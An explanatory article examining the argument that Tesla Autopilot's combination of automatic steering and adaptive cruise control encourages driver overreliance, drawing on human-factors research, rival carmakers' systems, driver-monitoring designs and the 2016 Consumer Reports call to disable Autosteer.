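# Tesla Autopilot and the argument that combining driver-assistance features encourages overreliance

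## What is combined, and why that might invite overreliance

Tesla Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that the US carmaker Tesla first released in October 2015. It ran two functions at the same time. One maintained the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and the other steered to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The driver could rest both feet and let the car follow the curves of a highway, but still had to watch the road and remained responsible for what the car did. In 2026 Tesla removed the steering function from its new cars.

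Critics argued that a driver who neither steers nor works the pedals stops paying attention, and that carmakers should not combine automated steering with automated speed control unless the car checks that the driver is attentive. They worried about overreliance, meaning that drivers would trust the system beyond what it can do and not be ready when it fails. Psychologists were making versions of this claim about human behavior decades before Tesla sold a car.

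### What each function leaves to the driver

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Tesla calls its version Traffic-Aware Cruise Control. The driver can rest their feet but still has to steer, and nobody can steer for long without looking at the road.

Lane-keeping assistance and lane centering have confusingly similar names. Lane-keeping assistance steers briefly when the car is about to leave its lane. The rest of the time, the driver does all the steering and may forget that the function exists. Lane centering, which Tesla calls Autosteer, steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane. A driver using lane centering alone would still work the pedals. When adaptive cruise control is also running, the driver no longer steers or works the pedals, but must still watch the traffic and the system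 and take over when something goes wrong.

Engineers classify these arrangements using a scale from SAE International, an association that writes technical standards. In the newest edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that drives itself wherever a human could. According to *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the education campaign PAVE, a Level 1 car provides lane centering or adaptive cruise control, and a Level 2 car provides both at the same time. Level 2 is also called partial automation or, more plainly, a "combined system." The 2021 edition of the standard excludes lane-keeping assistance and automatic emergency braking from the scale because neither does part of the driving on a sustained basis.

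At Levels 1 and 2 the human is still the driver, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", according to SAE International's one-page chart *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). The level describes the role the designers expect the human to play, regardless of what the human actually does. SAE International gives the example of someone who fails to watch the road while using adaptive cruise control. That person is still the driver, but is neglecting the role. A car's Level 2 label therefore doesn't indicate whether its driver is paying attention.

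### Three senses of "bundling"

People who object to "bundling" these functions may mean selling them in one package, switching them on with one control, or running them at the same time. The safety argument is mainly about the last of these. Someone who buys both functions in one option pack can still use only the cruise control. A car can also combine the functions without a famous brand name. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International discusses branded systems such as Autopilot alongside unbranded "feature bundles" that do much the same.

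Packaging features together makes it harder to tell from crash counts what effect each one has. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) found that BMW models with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar. Any difference in rear-end crashes might have come from the braking system, so Cicchino dropped that comparison.

A shared control matters because it can cause mode confusion, a driver's mistaken belief about which functions are on. One lever might start both functions, for example, while a tug on the wheel cancels the steering but leaves the cruise control running. The car holds its speed, and a driver who misses the change on the dashboard believes the car is still steering. This confusion seems to be common. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, surveyed 1,260 owners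 who regularly used combined systems from Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla. It showed them a video of a driver nudging the car from one side of its lane to the other. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that most believed their own car would keep helping to steer during such a maneuver. In the Tesla and General Motors systems, lane centering stops when the driver steers this way.

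### The argument, step by step

With both functions running, the driver's remaining task is to watch, and people watch poorly when little happens. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this problem, written about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft. It draws on laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to 1950, which showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. More happens on a highway than on a control-room dial, so the half-hour figure may not apply to driving. But the system failures that the driver has to catch can be as rare as any event in a control room.

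Reliable performance then builds trust. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring. They wrote that how well people monitor depends on their workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how clearly it displays its state. They used "abuse" to mean designers and managers automating functions without regard for the effect on human performance, which leaves the person with whatever the machine does not cover. Critics of combined systems are in effect accusing carmakers of abuse in this sense and predicting that it will result in misuse.

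The last step is that the driver is unready when a rare failure occurs. Operators who have not been controlling a process do not have its current state in mind, and they need time to build up that picture. Bainbridge mentions control-room staff who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. A driver has only seconds, and at 70 mph a car covers about 156 metres in five seconds.

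Much of Bainbridge's concern in the 1983 paper was that manual skills fade without use, which matters less for motorists who still drive by hand on most trips. But the paper's advice about very fast failures is stricter than anything Autopilot's critics asked for. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A strict reader could rule out Level 2 on that basis, even with driver monitoring.

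### The case for combining

Defenders of combined systems can point out that people who drive by hand also get tired, look at their phones and drift. If the car is centering itself and keeping its distance at that moment, the lapse is usually harmless. Lane-keeping assistance and emergency braking also catch lapses, but they act late. Cicchino acknowledges that continuous support could keep a dangerous situation from developing when a last-moment correction would not be enough. Some behavioral evidence also supports the defenders. Adaptive cruise control is associated with longer following distances, less tailgating and fewer lane changes, according to IIHS (2024). Cicchino also cites a study of Cadillac drivers on ordinary trips, in which hard braking was less likely with General Motors' combined system, Super Cruise, than with cruise control alone or neither.

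Carmakers mostly advertise these systems as a relief from stress and monotony (SAE Update, 2022), and a driver who is less fatigued after several hours might well notice more. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviewed simulator and on-road studies of workload and awareness rather than fatigue. It found that automation can improve drivers' awareness of their surroundings if they are motivated or instructed to look for things.

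That condition matters because awareness got worse when drivers took up other tasks. The evidence on fatigue is also mixed. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) cites research in which more reliable automation led to longer and more frequent eye blinks, a sign of more fatigue. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that combined systems prevent crashes beyond those that emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance already prevent. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that in June 2026 Jessica Jermakian, an IIHS vice president, still saw no benefit in the data from adaptive cruise control and lane centering. These findings don't prove harm, but they do mean that the opposing case rests more on mechanism than on results.

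Some arithmetic shows how both sides could be right about different cars. All the numbers here are invented. With a combined system running, a crash needs two misses:

crash rate = hazards the system misses × chance that the driver misses them too

Suppose a system misses ten hazards per million miles. Its driver has to step in fairly often, stays alert, and misses 2% of those ten, which gives 0.2 crashes per million miles. The carmaker then improves the system so that it misses only five hazards, but the driver comes to trust it and misses 6% of them, which gives 0.3 crashes. The better system crashes 50% more often. For the improvement to reduce crashes, the carmaker would have to keep the driver's miss rate below 4%.

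An unassisted driver who meets 100 hazards per million miles and misses one in 400 has a rate of 0.25 missed hazards per million miles. The cruder system's rate is lower than this, even though its driver is much less attentive, but the improved system's rate is not. So showing that drivers pay less attention under automation is not enough to show that they crash more. A carmaker also cannot show that a system is safe just by counting how rarely it fails, because safety also depends on how often the driver misses those failures.

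### Where the fault might lie

If the critics are right that drivers' attention drops too far, there are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies. The combination may be the problem because it removes the driver's last physical task, in which case either function would be acceptable alone. Automatic steering may be the problem, in which case lane centering is a problem even when the driver works the pedals. Or the combination may be workable, and the problem is weak monitoring of the driver.

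Much of the evidence cannot separate the effect of combining features from the effect of automating steering. De Winter and colleagues averaged drivers' ratings of their own workload over 32 studies and got 43.5% of the maximum for manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% with both speed and steering automated. In 12 studies that gave drivers tasks on an in-car screen, they completed 12% more with adaptive cruise control than when driving manually, and 161% more with both functions automated. The figures for both functions probably overstate the effect of a Level 2 car, because they include designs that let the driver look away. Both measures clearly change most when steering is automated as well as speed, but that step also introduces the combination, so either could explain the change.

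Separating the effect of combining features from the effect of lane centering requires testing lane centering alone. Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012) did that in a simulator at the University of Leeds, in *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*. Their 49 participants drove the same motorway three times, for about 45 minutes each, first manually, then with one function automated, then with both. They were free to eat, read or watch a DVD. Among the 25 who got cruise control on the second drive, the researchers counted 9 instances of eating when driving manually, 17 with cruise control and 14 with both functions. Among the 24 who got automatic steering instead, they counted 3, 22 and 33. Watching DVDs and looking away from the road ahead followed a similar pattern, with the steering group disengaging one drive earlier than the cruise control group.

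Carsten and colleagues explain this by a difference between the two tasks. Holding a speed on an open motorway is mostly reactive, whereas steering requires the driver to look ahead. De Winter and colleagues cite older research showing that someone steering by hand has to look at the road and correct at least every three seconds. On this account, steering acts as a kind of attention check, which lane centering removes.

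The experiment offers weak evidence that automated steering, rather than the combination of features, is to blame. The differences between the groups in DVD watching and overall gaze were not statistically significant, and the researchers had told all participants that the automation was 100% reliable, a claim no carmaker could truthfully make. The two explanations are even harder to separate on the road because some cars never offer lane centering by itself. In the 2017 Volvo S90 that Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent to volunteers in *Rinse and repeat*, it worked only with adaptive cruise control on. Removing lane centering would not show which explanation is right, because it would solve the problem whether the cause was the steering or the combination.

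The view that weak driver monitoring causes overreliance is easier to test, at least in principle. Researchers could keep the features combined, improve the monitoring, and see whether drivers stay attentive. Reagan and colleagues found that their volunteers grew more distracted or more inclined to let go of the wheel when using the combined system, and took this as support for better monitoring. But it is unclear whether a car can detect attention itself or only its outward signs.

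### How a car can keep its driver involved

Torque sensing, the older method, infers from small turning forces that the driver's hands are on the wheel. If the sensor registers none for a while, the car issues a warning. Holding the wheel is poor evidence of attention, since a driver can do it while reading a phone. Camera monitoring judges where the driver's head or eyes point. That is better evidence of attention, but a driver can face the road while thinking about something else, and cameras have flaws of their own. IIHS engineers cover the lens, obscure the driver's face and have the driver look down to see whether the car responds. None of the 14 systems in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* met all the requirements.

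The car's response to inattention matters too. IIHS recommended in 2020 that warnings escalate quickly, from a brief visual reminder to sounds or seat vibration and then to brake pulses. If the driver still does not respond, the car should slow to a stop with its hazard lights on and lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

Cooperative steering is meant to prevent the lapse rather than detect it. Drivers can steer within the lane without switching off lane centering, so they have less reason to leave the wheel alone. In the survey of owners, IIHS showed a video in which the car overtakes a trailer that has been weaving. Owners of cooperative systems were 48% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These are stated intentions, and the owners chose their own cars, so the design may not account for the whole gap.

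A carmaker can also limit where the system works. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions it was designed for, typically highways without junctions or crossing traffic. Some carmakers only describe this domain in the owner's manual, while others enforce it. In 2020, according to IIHS, Super Cruise was the only system that used satellite positioning to limit its use to particular highways.

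In the United States, two federal agencies respond when these measures fall short. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates road safety and can investigate suspected defects and seek recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates crashes, determines their causes and makes recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to change a car. In February 2020, for example, the NTSB attributed a fatal Tesla crash to Autopilot's limitations and the driver's overreliance and distraction. It called for driver-monitoring standards, which NHTSA and the carmakers would have to act on.

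## Carmakers that held back from combining steering and speed control

Before Tesla released Autopilot, several companies had cars that could steer and hold their speed at the same time, and some limited the system or kept it off the market. Hardly any did so by separating the two functions. Honda sold them together but left part of the steering to the driver. General Motors (GM) planned to sell them together but took years longer than it first promised. Google had its employees test the combination, then gave up on supervised driving.

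GM's existing Cadillacs came closest to keeping steering and speed control separate. Davies (2016), in *Cadillac delays CT6 Super Cruise to avoid Tesla controversy*, noted that the Escalade and the CTS-V offered adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as separate features. Even a driver who used both still had to steer, because Cadillac was reserving lane centering for its combined system, Super Cruise.

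### Honda's shared steering

Honda announced its Intelligent Driver Support system in September 1997. A camera detected the lane markings, a laser sensor measured the gap to the car ahead, and the car corrected its steering toward the middle of the lane. Honda (1997) presented the system as a way to compensate for drivers' careless errors. When Japan's transport ministry approved road tests in March 2000, Honda (2000) argued that drivers under less strain remain able to notice changes on the road and respond in time. Defenders of Autopilot later made a similar argument about fatigue.

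The system went on sale on the Accord in October 2002. In June 2003 it became standard on the most expensive version of the Inspire, a Japanese sedan. Honda (2003) said the Inspire's steering and cruise functions worked together to reduce the burden of highway driving. Honda called the steering function a Lane Keeping Assist System, but it was closer to lane centering than to lane-keeping assistance because it helped hold the car near the middle of the lane and followed gentle bends.

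Honda's engineers deliberately left the driver some of the work. In *Development of a Driver Assistance System*, Ishida, Tanaka and colleagues (2003) explain that they built the system around cooperation between driver and car out of concern that such devices would reduce drivers' motivation. *Development, evaluation and introduction of a lane keeping assistance system* (2004) calls this idea "joint driving" and says it aims to reduce workload without reducing motivation. Honda's publicity for a later European Accord said that the system supplied up to 80% of the steering force and the driver supplied the last 20%. The cars of 2002 and 2003 may have divided the work differently.

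Road testers found that, at least on easy roads, the car could follow a bend with the driver's hands off the wheel, even though an 80% share, taken literally, means that it would run wide. PistonHeads reported that the Accord did this on gentle motorway bends. A timer limited how long drivers could let go, but the testers disagree about its length. Auto Express' *Honda Accord 2006 review* says that the system gives a warning after 10 seconds and then stops steering, while PistonHeads gives 20 seconds and O'Grady (2006), in *The Honda Accord*, about half a minute. Carsales, testing a Honda in Australia, found that the system disabled itself after five seconds without input. Honda may have set the timer differently for different markets or model years.

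Auto Express described the timer as a safeguard against people reading the paper or shaving on their commute. The steering was probably the stronger part of Honda's design. It was an early form of cooperative steering that the driver could override with little effort.

Honda told reviewers that the car did not drive itself. Auto Express called it the first self-driving production model anyway, and O'Grady's headline called it a car that steers itself. So the press was exaggerating what systems that combined steering and speed control could do nine years before Tesla named its own Autopilot.

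### General Motors watches its drivers

GM set out to measure drivers' attention, whereas Honda had started from a worry about motivation. *Driving automation forward human factors for limited-ability autonomous driving systems*, from the US Federal Highway Administration, describes a three-year study of driver engagement by GM and the parts maker Delphi under one of the agency's research programs. The researchers used a driving simulator in Indianapolis and, with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, a GM test track in Michigan. They compared steering by hand with automated steering while adaptive cruise control was on.

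The simulator had a real Ford Focus cab and a 180-degree view. According to Purdue University's *Driving Simulation and Modeling*, the researchers gave drivers secondary tasks, staged road events during some of them, and compared a traditional display with an "intelligent" one.

In June 2012, Automotive Fleet's *GM Study Finds Driver Assistance Systems Help Focus Attention on Road* reported that monitoring and assistance features, such as a forward collision alert, increased drivers' focus on the road ahead by 126% when automated steering was operating. This figure compares combined systems with and without these features. It doesn't show that people watched the road more with automated steering than when steering by hand, although a reader of the headline might think so.

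The figure also suggests how little drivers were watching without the extra features. Automotive Fleet doesn't define "focus," but suppose it means the share of time spent looking ahead. That share cannot exceed 100%, and a rise of 126% multiplies it by 2.26, so:

starting share ≤ 100% ÷ 2.26 ≈ 44%

On that reading, drivers who were busy with another task and had no alerts looked at the road less than half the time.

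Another result from the project is more relevant to the case against combining the features. *Human Factors Studies of Next-generation Vehicular Technology*, a set of slides by Thomas Dingus, the Virginia Tech institute's director, compares the combined system with adaptive cruise control alone. With automated steering added, drivers spent 33% more time looking away from the road ahead, and their excessively long glances lasted 27% longer. They also did more of the riskiest things, such as watching DVDs, reading and texting. Automotive Fleet's account had made drivers' behavior sound much safer by stressing that they looked away often but briefly.

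Dingus doesn't say how many drivers took part or how much they looked away to begin with. A 33% increase could mean a rise from 15% of the time to 20%, or from 45% to 60%. The technical paper, by Robert Llaneras of Virginia Tech and GM's Jeremy Salinger and Charles Green, appears in the *Proceedings of the 7th International Driving Symposium on Human Factors* (2013). Its title refers to drivers' "allocation of visual attention to the forward roadway."

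The comparison supports one of the critics' points, that drivers watch the road less with both functions running than with cruise control only. But it did not test lane centering alone, as the Leeds experiment did, so it can't show whether the steering or the combination caused this.

Salinger gave a less formal account at an industry meeting in June 2013. According to the blogger Brad Templeton's write-up, *AUVSI Driverless Car Summit Part 2* (2013), GM had not told people in its test-track cars what they couldn't do, and they very quickly began texting, reading and fiddling with things in the back while the experimenters watched in some fear.

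Neither GM nor Virginia Tech concluded that steering and speed control should stay separate. Salinger said GM was planning "countermeasures" to keep drivers watching, but didn't specify them. Llaneras argued that drivers already take risks with their phones, and that automation "with the proper safeguards might be better than what is happening" on the roads. Dingus wanted systems robust enough to cope with a driver much less vigilant than one driving by hand.

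### Google's commuters

One of Templeton's readers objected that GM could hardly expect people to pay attention when it hadn't asked them to. Google did ask drivers to pay attention when, in the fall of 2012, it lent Lexus cars to employees who volunteered to use them on the freeway part of their commute. The employees merged by hand, settled into one lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew that a camera was recording them.

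Volunteers who tried Google's self-driving system liked it. *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), from the Google project later named Waymo, describes a woman who found she had the energy to exercise and cook after work. But the volunteers did not pay attention as they had promised. One man turned around at 65 mph to look in the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Google concluded that people trust a technology very quickly once they see it work, and decided to build cars that need no human help.

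The company was also worried about how long drivers take to regain control. It cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to do so safely, and a NHTSA study in which the slowest participants took up to 17 seconds to respond to alerts and take over. Carmakers have to design for slow drivers too, and at 65 mph a car covers about 490 metres in 17 seconds.

This vivid story is weak evidence. Google gave no count of lapses or hours driven, and X, the Google laboratory where the project began, says only that a handful of employees took part. The account dates from October 2015, three years after the trial and the same month as Autopilot's release. At that time, Google had a commercial interest in arguing that supervised driving was not worth pursuing. Google also says it made its decision partly to serve people who cannot drive at all.

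Even so, the trial is hard to dismiss, because the drivers were Google employees who had been given instructions and were being filmed. It suggests that filming drivers and having them promise to pay attention are not enough to keep them attentive. The trial doesn't show whether warning drivers when they looked away would have worked better. Google considered such features but doesn't describe testing one.

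Ford announced a plan like Google's to skip systems such as Super Cruise and go straight to cars that would need no steering wheel or pedals, according to WardsAuto's *Cadillac Plans to Steer Clear of Driverless Cars*. The article gives no reason, so the plan isn't evidence that Ford had seen its own drivers doze off. Ford later sold a combined system, BlueCruise.

Volvo showed less restraint. At the 2013 meeting, Templeton found it the most ambitious of the carmakers. It wanted nobody to be killed or seriously injured in a new Volvo by 2020, and believed it needed fully self-driving cars to achieve that. In the meantime it sold Pilot Assist, which combined steering and speed control.

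Most carmakers could not easily follow Google even if they agreed with it. Christian Schumacher of the parts maker Continental pointed out at the same meeting that the driver is the physical backup in an ordinary car. If the steering motor or brake pump fails, the driver can still turn the wheel or press the pedal by force. A car designed to work without a driver's help needs backup systems for both steering and braking. Carmakers could sell automation without that redesign if the driver supervised it.

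### What rivals were selling

In June 2013, Templeton expected Mercedes and BMW to launch combined systems for traffic jams that year, with Audi and Volvo soon after. Durbin and Krisher (2016) reported in *Tesla isn't alone with cars that can nearly drive themselves* that by August 2016, ten months after Autopilot's release, most luxury cars and some ordinary ones, such as the Honda Civic, could hold a set speed, brake automatically and stay centered in their lane. When Tesla added automatic lane changes, Mercedes quickly did the same. Adrian Lund, then president of IIHS, did not think Tesla was far ahead in technology.

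That description covers steering of very different strengths. ManualsLib's *Functions included in the LKA*, an extract from an owner's manual for the Lexus GS 350, describes only "a slight steering torque" to help the driver stay in the lane. According to the manual, this help is active only when the radar cruise control is on and the car is going faster than about 45 mph, so Lexus did combine the two functions in this car.

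Price separated Tesla from its rivals more clearly. Autopilot cost $2,500 on a Model S that started at $66,000, or about 4% of the car's price. Mercedes charged $11,250 for its package on an E-Class that started at $52,150, or about 22%, although the package also included keyless entry, satellite radio and an air filter. Lund said that traditional carmakers tended to make these functions harder and more expensive to get. A high price limits how many people use a system, but it doesn't make those users more attentive.

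Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that the company's cars could drive better than people, while older carmakers presented the same functions as modest safety options, though with exceptions. Mercedes withdrew an advertisement in 2016 after the magazine Consumer Reports complained that it implied the E-Class could drive itself. An Infiniti advertisement for the Q50 sedan clearly depicted overreliance, showing a driver thinking about projects and deadlines while the car monitored the road for hazards.

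### Why Super Cruise was late

GM first announced Super Cruise for its 2015 Cadillacs, but by June 2013 it had postponed the system until later in the decade. Templeton suspected that GM could not find a good way to keep drivers attentive. The known options were to make drivers keep touching the wheel, watch their eyes with a camera, or have them press a button every so often, and any of these could annoy drivers enough to spoil the product.

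GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, then promised the system for the fall of 2016 on the Cadillac CT6. In January 2016 GM delayed it again, to 2017. "It will come out when it is ready," said Mark Reuss, GM's head of product (Autoblog, 2016). GM said that getting the technology right and doing it safely mattered most. It gave no more specific reason, according to Gardner Web's *GM Delays Super Cruise Self-Driving Feature*. Davies put the Tesla controversy in the headline, but GM doesn't mention Tesla in either of its statements in the article.

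The fatal Autopilot crash in Florida happened in May 2016, so it cannot explain the January delay, but it did make GM's caution look wise. That July, The Drive's *Drive Wire for July 25, 2016* (2016) reported that Barra said GM would "step back" and reevaluate autonomous technology.

The most specific explanation came from Lyndon Lie, the CT6's chief engineer, who told WardsAuto that GM had to rethink how the system handled complicated interchanges, bridges and tunnels. GM would have had to fix these technical limits however attentive the driver was. Durbin and Krisher are right that GM delayed Super Cruise because of safety concerns, but those concerns were at least partly about whether the car could steer well enough. The attention studies had a clearer influence on the system's design, which tracked the driver's eyes and worked only on roads that GM had mapped.

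GM's executives did not think that combining the functions was a mistake in itself. In *GM Content to Take Slow Lane toward “Super Cruise” Autonomous Features* (2016), Reuss compared Super Cruise to an aircraft's autopilot, saying that it reduces fatigue and increases the driver's awareness over a longer period. The test-track results give little support to the claim about awareness.

Regulation probably mattered less to the delay than it might seem. The US had no specific rules for these systems, and Barra said she was anxious to see the guidelines federal officials were writing. Mark Rosekind, who ran NHTSA, warned in July 2016 that delaying technology that improves safety could lead to deaths. But his agency also had doubts about GM's main safeguard. If a driver ignored every warning, Super Cruise would slow the car to a stop and turn on its hazard lights, but a car stopped on a highway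 is also a hazard. *GM's 'Super Cruise' Continues Its Slow Plod to Production* (Willems, 2016) reports that, in a letter released that November, NHTSA asked GM to make sure this fallback did not itself pose "an unreasonable risk to safety". The letter came ten months after GM had moved the launch to 2017.

Liability is another plausible motive, though GM's executives did not cite it and a company would have little reason to advertise it. Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said that carmakers don't deploy such systems "because they know that things can fail," which could reflect fear of lawsuits as well as concern for drivers. Waiting put GM at a commercial disadvantage, since Mercedes was already selling a similar system. But it suited the image of Cadillac, whose president, Johan de Nysschen, said that removing the driver was foreign to the brand.

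Electrek's *GM's response to Tesla's Autopilot, 'Super Cruise', finally coming out* reports that GM finally announced Super Cruise in 2017, for the 2018 CT6. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel for long stretches, as long as the car detected that they were watching the road. Honda had allowed this only for seconds at a time, but it now sells a hands-off system in some countries, with a camera that checks the driver's face and posture, according to its *Advanced In Lane Driving with Hands-off Capability*.

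## How Autopilot combined the two, and the 2016 call to switch Autosteer off

Every Model S built since late 2014 had a forward camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors, which Traffic-Aware Cruise Control already used. On 14 October 2015 Tesla released version 7.0 of its software, which added automatic steering, called Autosteer, to as many as 60,000 owners' cars, according to CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla’s Autopilot mode is here* (2015). Owners who had been steering while the car kept its distance could now let it do both.

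In an announcement quoted by GPS World, Tesla promised that Autopilot would take over the "most tedious and potentially dangerous" parts of driving, but said the driver was still responsible for the car. Not everyone stressed that responsibility. Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla Motors goes 'no hands’ with autopilot software* summed up the update as "no-hands cruise control". According to CleanTechnica's *What Driving A Tesla Model S With Autosteer Is Like (Videos)* (2015), Tesla had also let a few journalists try Autosteer in New York City traffic, although it intended the function for highways.

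### One lever for both functions

The driver started both functions with the cruise control lever. According to Tesla's *Model S Owner's Manual* for version 8.0, one brief pull started cruise control, and two pulls in quick succession started Autosteer as well. Electrek described the same double pull in the test version of 7.0. On the instrument panel, a speedometer icon turned blue when cruise control was active, and a steering wheel icon turned blue when Autosteer was active. Drivers first had to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen, and a message reminded them to pay attention each time they started it.

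The NTSB's 2017 report on a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, explains that Autosteer became available only after the driver had activated cruise control. Drivers could still use cruise control alone. Tesla kept this arrangement in later cars. As with the Volvo S90, researchers therefore cannot tell from owners' driving whether the steering alone makes people inattentive or whether the combination does.

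Pressing the brake or pushing the lever away switched off both functions, but turning the wheel switched off only Autosteer. This could lead to mode confusion. A driver who grabbed the wheel to steer around debris might believe they had taken over completely, but the car would still accelerate back to its set speed if it had slowed and the road ahead was clear. The main clue was that one icon had turned gray while the other was still blue.

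Autosteer was therefore the opposite of cooperative steering, in which Honda had deliberately left drivers some of the steering. According to the manual, the car recognized hands on the wheel from light resistance, or from the driver turning it too gently to "retake control". So drivers had to apply enough force to be detected but not enough to cancel Autosteer, which gave them a reason to leave the wheel alone.

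### Where it worked, and for how long without hands

Tesla told owners to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The car enforced neither rule strictly. The NTSB found that drivers could activate Autosteer on any road with adequate lane markings. On roads without a center divider, the system limited the car to 5 mph above the speed limit, or to 45 mph if it could not detect the limit, but drivers could override this by pressing the accelerator. On a divided highway with side roads and driveways, it allowed speeds up to 90 mph.

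The car already used satellite positioning, map data and its camera to identify the type of road it was on. Tesla used that information to limit speed on some roads, but could also have used it to restrict Autosteer to its operational design domain.

Drivers could also let go of the wheel for several minutes at highway speeds, according to Fortune's *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016). Soon after the launch, owners posted videos of themselves doing so, and Musk expressed concern about people doing "crazy things". Tesla introduced new limits in January 2016. Wiesenfelder's *Tesla Autopilot*, a Cars.com road test of version 7.1, mentions a speed restriction on residential roads among the changes.

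In version 7.1, the first warning above 45 mph still came only after the system had gone one to five minutes without detecting the driver's hands on the wheel, and later if the car was following another vehicle. At 45 mph or below, there was no warning except on some curves. The first warning was a message on the instrument panel. If the driver did not respond, a chime followed, then a louder chime and another message, and finally the car slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Drivers could reset the sequence as often as they liked by touching the wheel.

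Wiesenfelder found that comparable systems stopped steering after five to 20 seconds without hands on the wheel. At 65 mph a car covers about a third of a mile in 20 seconds and more than five miles in five minutes. But he doubted the value of a safety feature that keeps switching itself off. A driver who has drifted off might be in more danger if the car stops steering. That is a good reason to keep steering during a lapse, but it doesn't justify waiting minutes to warn the driver. Tesla could have warned drivers after 15 seconds and continued to steer.

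### Why Tesla sensed hands and not eyes

Autopilot measured torque on the steering wheel to judge whether drivers were engaged. According to the NTSB, the weight of a person's hands on the wheel was enough to register. Infiniti, Mercedes, BMW, Audi and Volvo also used this method. Autopilot's long wait before warning the driver was more unusual.

The NTSB called steering torque (force on the wheel) "a poor surrogate" for engagement because driving is mostly a visual task. Drivers could also defeat the sensor, so a reading did not prove that someone was holding the wheel.

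Engineers had at least two alternatives, according to SlashGear's *Smarter Autopilot Attention Tracking Reportedly Vetoed By Tesla Execs [Updated]*. Contact sensors in the rim of the wheel could detect hands more often but wouldn't have shown where the driver was looking, which an eye-tracking camera could do. In May 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla's engineers had repeatedly discussed adding such sensors. Some developers had worried about drivers' attention as early as 2015, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Didn't Add Eye-Tracking And Steering Wheel Sensors To Autopilot Over Cost*.

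The Journal reported that executives, including Musk, had rejected the idea because of cost, doubts about effectiveness and the risk of annoying drivers. The evidence for cost comes from an unnamed person quoted in Ubergizmo (2018): "It came down to cost, and Elon was confident we wouldn't need it." Musk called the report false and said Tesla had rejected eye tracking "for being ineffective, not for cost". Green Car Reports attributes the concern about annoying drivers to Musk, but that claim also comes from people the Journal did not name.

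Musk publicly gave only one of these reasons, ineffectiveness. He added that Tesla's car was the safest on the road, which is irrelevant to whether a camera can detect where a driver is looking. Thubron, in *Tesla refutes reports it rejected extra autopilot safety features over costs*, mentions a more specific worry, that eye tracking might not work for all drivers. That concern was reasonable in 2015 but less convincing by 2018, when GM was selling Super Cruise with a camera aimed at the driver.

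In its official statement, Tesla said it had "explored many technologies" and chosen a sensor in the steering together with visual and audible alerts, according to a post on Tesla Motors Club (2018). That doesn't settle why the company decided against eye tracking, but the reported reasons are compatible. If Musk was confident that Tesla wouldn't need eye tracking, a modest cost or a few irritated customers might have been enough to rule it out.

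### Consumer Reports asks Tesla to disable Autosteer

The Williston crash in May 2016 brought these design choices to public attention. On 14 July, Consumer Reports (2016) called on Tesla to disable Autosteer until it had updated the feature to check that drivers kept their hands on the wheel. The magazine also wanted Tesla to drop the name Autopilot, give owners clearer guidance on the system's use and limits, and stop releasing features that affect safety as unfinished "beta" software.

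Consumer Reports testers had taken their hands off the wheel of a Model X on a long, straight road and waited more than three minutes for a warning. It also contrasted Tesla with Ford, which was avoiding systems that needed human oversight. Ford spokesman Alan Hall said the company was first researching how to ensure that drivers could regain control in time.

Consumer Reports' first demand, to disable Autosteer, would have separated the two functions. Owners would have kept cruise control, which did not depend on Autosteer, and automatic emergency braking, which was a separate system. But Consumer Reports wanted Autosteer off only until Tesla improved its monitoring of drivers, so its position was closer to blaming weak monitoring than to blaming the combination. The check it asked for was also fairly weak, since a driver reading a phone with one hand on the wheel would have passed it.

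Tesla declined to switch Autosteer off, replying that it made decisions "on the basis of real-world data, not speculation by media", and that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance". It said customers had driven 130 million miles on Autopilot with one confirmed death.

One death is too few to establish a reliable rate, and Tesla also made the wrong comparison. Consumer Reports had not proposed removing all assistance, so Tesla needed to show that adding Autosteer made people safer than cruise control and emergency braking alone. The figure it gave doesn't address that.

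Tesla and Consumer Reports also meant different things by "beta". Four days before Consumer Reports published its demands, Musk had defined it as any system with less than a billion miles of real-world driving, according to Fortune's *Consumer Reports Urges Tesla to Disable Auto Steering* (2016). Autopilot had 13% of those miles, and in practice only customers could drive the rest. To meet the demand to finish testing first, Tesla would have had to adopt a different standard.

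### The break with Mobileye

Mobileye, the Israeli firm that made Autopilot's camera and computer system, ended its relationship with Tesla in July 2016. That September its chairman, Amnon Shashua, told Reuters that Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety".

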